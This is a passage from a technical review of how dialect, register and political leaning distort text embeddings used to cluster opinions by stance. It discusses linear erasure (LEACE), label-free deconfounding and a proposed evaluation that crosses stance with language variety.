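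The researchers then had each model match messy sentences with their standard versions. For Reddit sentences, the wrong candidates were other sentences. For sentences with artificial errors, the wrong candidates also included decoys with nearly the same words but a different meaning, for example with a number or name replaced.

| Model | Average distance, Reddit | Wrong matches, Reddit | Average distance, artificial errors | Wrong matches with decoys |
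|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 0.09 | 4.06% | 0.05 | 13.17% |
| RoLASER | 0.06 | 2.34% | 0.00 | 1.22% |
| c-RoLASER | 0.05 | 3.80% | 0.01 | 15.74% |

On Reddit, c-RoLASER brought the two versions of a sentence closest together but barely improved the matching. With decoys, it made more mistakes than the original model despite a much smaller average distance. Nishimwe and colleagues attribute this to its failure to reproduce LASER's embeddings of standard sentences. For stance too, the distance to the right match means little unless it is compared with the distance to the wrong ones. RoLASER's success is encouraging because it shows that training on paired versions can make a model much less sensitive to spelling without losing small differences in meaning. Nobody seems to have tried the same approach with dialect pairs and opposing opinions as decoys.

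*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested dialect and political leaning in five current embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and used a keyword search for comparison.

The dialect test used 4,999 health questions in mainstream English. Existing rule-based methods added features of African American English to produce three versions of each. The models had to find the correct doctor's reply among 112,165. Each question scored 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct reply, so dropping from first place to second halves the score. All five models scored lower on the African American English versions, and also on about 650 real questions that a classifier had marked as African American English than on a similar number marked as mainstream.

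The paired questions keep the content fixed but can read oddly, as in "how might can that renal functions be monitored". The real questions sound natural, but the two groups may ask about different conditions. Since the two comparisons agree despite their different weaknesses, dialect probably affects the ranking, at least when the model has to pick one reply from a huge collection. Grouping answers into two sides is a coarser task and may be less sensitive to dialect.

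For political leaning, a language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. Both questions in a pair covered the same story from the same angle, such as fairness or economics, but one leaned left and the other right. The researchers scored the top k articles by

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

For example, the lean is 0.4 when the top ten articles include six that lean right and two that lean left. Every model returned articles that leaned more in the direction of the question. The same happened with real questions from Reddit. Vocabulary doesn't seem to explain this fully, because most of the gap in the synthetic sets remained after controlling for an overall measure of wording differences, for both dialect and leaning.

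Tang and colleagues worry that embeddings in a search engine place texts from the same political side close together, but an analyst grouping opinions wants roughly this. The embeddings also contain dialect, and the study can't show whether dialect or political leaning matters more, because its two experiments use separate texts and scores and no question varies both. Political leaning is also broader than a position on one policy.

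A language model that labels stance may also make more errors on some dialects. Yang found that language models from four families, including GPT-5.5, solved reasoning problems less accurately in African American English than in standard English. Labelling stance is much easier than solving those problems, so the gap may be smaller or absent, but an analyst who measures only one error rate for the whole collection would miss any gap. Rewriting responses as plain claims carries the same risk, because the model must first interpret the dialect correctly.

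### A good score that fails every dissenter

Suppose 100 people answer a for-or-against question. Half write in a dialect, and most of them take the opposite side from most of the other half. Suppose also that the clusters follow dialect alone, and the analyst labels each cluster with its majority stance.

| Group | For | Against | The cluster's label | People misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dialect speakers | 40 | 10 | For | 10 |
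| 50 others | 10 | 40 | Against | 10 |

The clusters contain no information about stance beyond what dialect already provides, yet they place 80 of the 100 people on the right side. Cohen's kappa is 0.6, which many analysts would accept, and the totals are exactly right, with 50 people for and 50 against. The only people they misplace are those who disagree with most of their group, namely every dialect speaker who is against and every non-dialect speaker who is for.

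The same clusters would score only 50% if each half of the respondents were evenly divided between supporters and opponents. A high score on one collection may therefore depend more on who responded than on how well the model groups by stance. An analyst can check for this by calculating the error rate separately for supporters and opponents within each variety. This requires only a labelled sample that covers all four combinations of stance and variety.

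Even when the groups are correct, an analyst who quotes the most typical answers from each can leave out dialect speakers. In the four-point model, suppose a cluster contains only supporters, and a fraction p of them write in the dialect. The cluster's centre is 2(1 − p)v from the dialect speakers' answers and 2pv from the other supporters' answers. If p is 8.7%, these distances are 1.83v and 0.17v, so the answers closest to the centre all come from people who don't write in the dialect.

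*Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (Keswani and Celis, 2020) reports a similar problem with seven older, standard summarisation methods, which select a small set of tweets to represent a larger collection. Each collection had 5,000 tweets, and the share in African American English ranged from 8.7%, as in the full dataset, to 90%. Summaries of 50 tweets contained a smaller share of African American English than the collections they came from, even when it made up more than half of the tweets. Results varied more when all the tweets contained the same keyword, and two methods overrepresented the dialect when that keyword was "morning". Most of these methods score tweets by word counts or shared words, so the results are a reason for caution about automatic selection but don't show how modern embeddings perform.

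### How much register matters

One error analysis suggests that register hardly matters for stance. GPT-4o sorted 913 errors made by Blair and colleagues' tuned model and attributed only three (0.3%) to a mismatch in style or register. It attributed 61.0% to surface similarity, 20.5% to participants having written too little, and 16.9% to subtle differences in values.

This is weak evidence, because register had little chance to cause errors in this data. Each comparison stays within one conversation or survey, where people tend to write in similar ways. The surveys do compare participants' informal opinions with polished statements written by a language model, but both candidate statements are polished, so neither has an advantage. If only five comparisons had involved a mismatch in register and the model had got three of them wrong, the figure would still be 0.3%, while the error rate for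 mismatches would be 60%.

The categories also overlap. Suppose a model places a formal supporting text closer to a formal opposing text than to an informal supporting one. GPT-4o had to choose a single cause and could reasonably have labeled this surface similarity. It was given only the texts, not the vectors, so its answers are plausible guesses. A better check would be to rewrite one text in another register and see whether the ranking changes.

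Register has a much larger effect when a collection mixes sources. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) embedded 5,000 tweets by US senators with 5,000 summaries of congressional bills and divided them into 25 clusters. Some clusters were almost all tweets and others almost all bill summaries, even though both kinds of text covered subjects such as immigration. The researchers suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers often fill each training batch from a single source, so the model gets little practice at comparing texts across sources. A public body that pools emails, web forms and legal submissions could have the same problem, although tweets and bills differ in purpose as well as register.

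### Removing the source from the vectors

Fan and colleagues remove the effect of the source with linear erasure, using a method called LEACE. It needs no retraining and works on finished embeddings:

1. Label every text with the attribute to remove, for example 1 for a tweet and 0 for a bill.
2. Embed the texts and calculate how each number in the vector varies with the label.
3. Rescale the space so that the vectors have the same spread in every direction.
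4. Remove the direction that varies with the label, or several directions if there are more than two sources.
5. Undo the rescaling and shift the vectors so that their overall average is unchanged.

In mathematical terms, the method looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings X as little as possible while removing their covariance with the labels C:

minimise E|PX − X|² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

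The solution is

P = I − W⁺(WΣ)(WΣ)⁺W

where Σ is the covariance between the embeddings and the labels, W is the rescaling from the third step and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, a general form of the inverse. With two sources, zero covariance means that both have the same average vector. On the texts used to fit P, no linear classifier can then predict the source better than by always guessing the more common one.

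When the four-point model has equal numbers in each position, erasing the language variety leaves only the stance axis. The projection learned from votes also left only that axis.

Fan and colleagues measured the benefit of erasure with purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster. They used ten embedding models and 21 policy topics. For bills mixed with newspaper articles, purity rose from 0.22–0.38 to 0.37–0.55, depending on the model. Some combinations gained little. For example, purity hardly changed for executive orders and newspapers with the smallest E5 model. The effect can be much larger when the source dominates the vectors. With summaries of Swiss court cases in German and Italian, one multilingual model found the matching summary in the other language 18% of the time before erasure and 83% afterwards.

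These tests show that a text's source can dominate the distances between embeddings and that a simple calculation can largely correct this. However, none of them involved stance, and the purity figures come from bills, executive orders and news, not tweets.

### When the erased attribute carries the stance

The derivation assumes that the source and the content are uncorrelated. Fan and colleagues warn that the method can distort the content when they are correlated, as in the 100-person example. Dialect speakers there average 0.6s on the stance axis, because 40 of them are at s and 10 at −s. The others average −0.6s. Erasure has to make these averages equal, so besides removing the variety axis, it moves every dialect speaker by 0.6s towards "against" and everyone else by 0.6s towards "for".

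| Group | People | Position before erasure | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers, for | 40 | s | 0.4s |
| Dialect speakers, against | 10 | −s | −1.6s |
| Others, for | 10 | s | 1.6s |
| Others, against | 40 | −s | −0.4s |

Everyone is still on the correct side of zero, so k-means would now place all 100 people correctly. But the two largest groups are now only 0.8s apart, down from 2s, and real texts are never this tidy. Suppose other features of the texts scatter each person's position around these values with a standard deviation of 0.5s. If the analyst could remove only the variety axis, a split at zero would misplace about 2 people in 100. After erasure, it misplaces about 17, nearly as many as the clusters that followed dialect alone. The errors now fall almost entirely on people who share the majority view of their own group, instead of on dissenters.

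The more strongly dialect correlates with stance, the more stance information is lost by erasing dialect from the embeddings. If everyone in the dialect were for and everyone else against, erasure would remove stance entirely. The adjusted vectors also no longer show that dialect speakers are more supportive on average, which is a real finding.

One possible remedy is to fit the eraser on a sample with equal numbers of answers for and against in each variety, then apply it to the whole collection. The averages in such a sample differ only in variety, so erasure leaves the stance axis unchanged. Fitting the eraser on paired rewrites of the same answers would do the same without stance labels. Fan and colleagues found that erasers fitted on one collection did not harm search in others, so applying one beyond its original texts is at least feasible, though this is untested for stance.

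### Erasure without labels

The people running a consultation usually know whether an answer came by email or web form, but not which dialect the writer speaks. Keswani and Celis point out that dialect on social media changes too quickly for a classifier to label every post accurately. Citizens may also object to a public body guessing their background from their grammar.

In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such labels. One method removes the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Another groups the embeddings with k-means and treats the clusters as the labels to erase. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, clustering worked as well as the true language labels, raising the share of matching summaries in the top ten results from 49% to 97%.

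They also tried the mixture of bills and tweets. A linear classifier identified the source perfectly before erasure and scored 0.61 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. Erasure with the true labels gave practically the same score. They did not test whether the tweets and bills then grouped better by content. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, the clusters matched the sources fairly well with one embedding model but barely at all with another.

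Some traces of the source remain even with true labels. On the Swiss and US court summaries, a nonlinear classifier still scored 0.92 and 0.88 after the standard method. K-means could pick up these traces if, for instance, texts from one source are more scattered than those from another.

For opinions, the bigger danger is that these methods remove whatever difference is largest in the collection. In the four-point model, when v exceeds s, k-means separates the points by variety, so erasing that difference leaves stance. When s exceeds v, k-means separates them by stance, and erasure removes what the analyst wants. The method therefore does serious harm when the original clusters were already right, and an analyst without labels can't tell whether they were. Kiepura and colleagues studied only language and source. They did not test writing style or genre, or what happens when the erased attribute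 correlates with meaning.

### A test that crosses stance and variety

A direct test needs texts for and against the same proposal in each dialect or register. With two dialects, this gives four groups. A study of register could compare formal submissions with social media posts in the same way, but should keep dialect constant so that its effect isn't mistaken for that of register.

The texts should come from people who write in these varieties, since generated dialect may be too close to the standard. Speakers of each dialect should label the stances, because outsiders may misread them. A second set could pair people's answers with their own rewrites in the other variety. The first set shows how grouping works on a real collection, and the pairs separate the effect of dialect from differences in argument.

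Group size matters because the key results are error rates within groups. If the true error rate is 20%, the standard error with 100 texts per group is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The difference between two groups then has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the test would often miss a gap of less than about 11 points. With 400 texts per group, that limit falls to under 6.

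As in the clustering test proposed earlier, the researcher would embed every text with no prompt, with a prompt that names the proposal but asks about something other than stance ("Identify the places this response on rent control mentions"), and with a stance prompt. The researcher should try at least five wordings of the stance prompt, one of which could add "regardless of how it is written". K-means would then divide each set of embeddings into two clusters.

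For each prompt, the researcher should report four error rates, one for supporters and one for opponents in each variety. Estimating s and v directly would also help. Half the distance between the centres of supporters and opponents within a variety gives s, and half the distance between the centres of the two varieties on the same side gives v. A prompt works if it raises s relative to v.

The researcher should repeat the test on a skewed selection of the same texts, using the proportions from the 100-person example. A model that groups by variety will score about 50% on the balanced texts and 80% on the skewed ones, while one that groups by stance should score about the same on both. The researcher could also use the two collections to compare a prompt with a tuned model, a language model's labels and an eraser fitted on balanced texts.

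A triplet test would take less work as a first step. The anchor is an opinion in one dialect, the positive is the same opinion in the other dialect, and the negative is the opposite opinion in the anchor's dialect, with as few changes as possible. Yang's tweets come from a set of about 2,000 pairs, so someone would only have to write the opposite version of those that express an opinion. Half the triplets should use the standard version as the anchor, because a model might handle one direction better than the other.

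The analyst should choose a prompt by its error rate in the worst group rather than its average error rate, and then check it on a different proposal. A prompt with error rates of 5%, 5%, 5% and 45% has the same average as one with 15% in every group, but it would miscount nearly half of the dissenters in one group.
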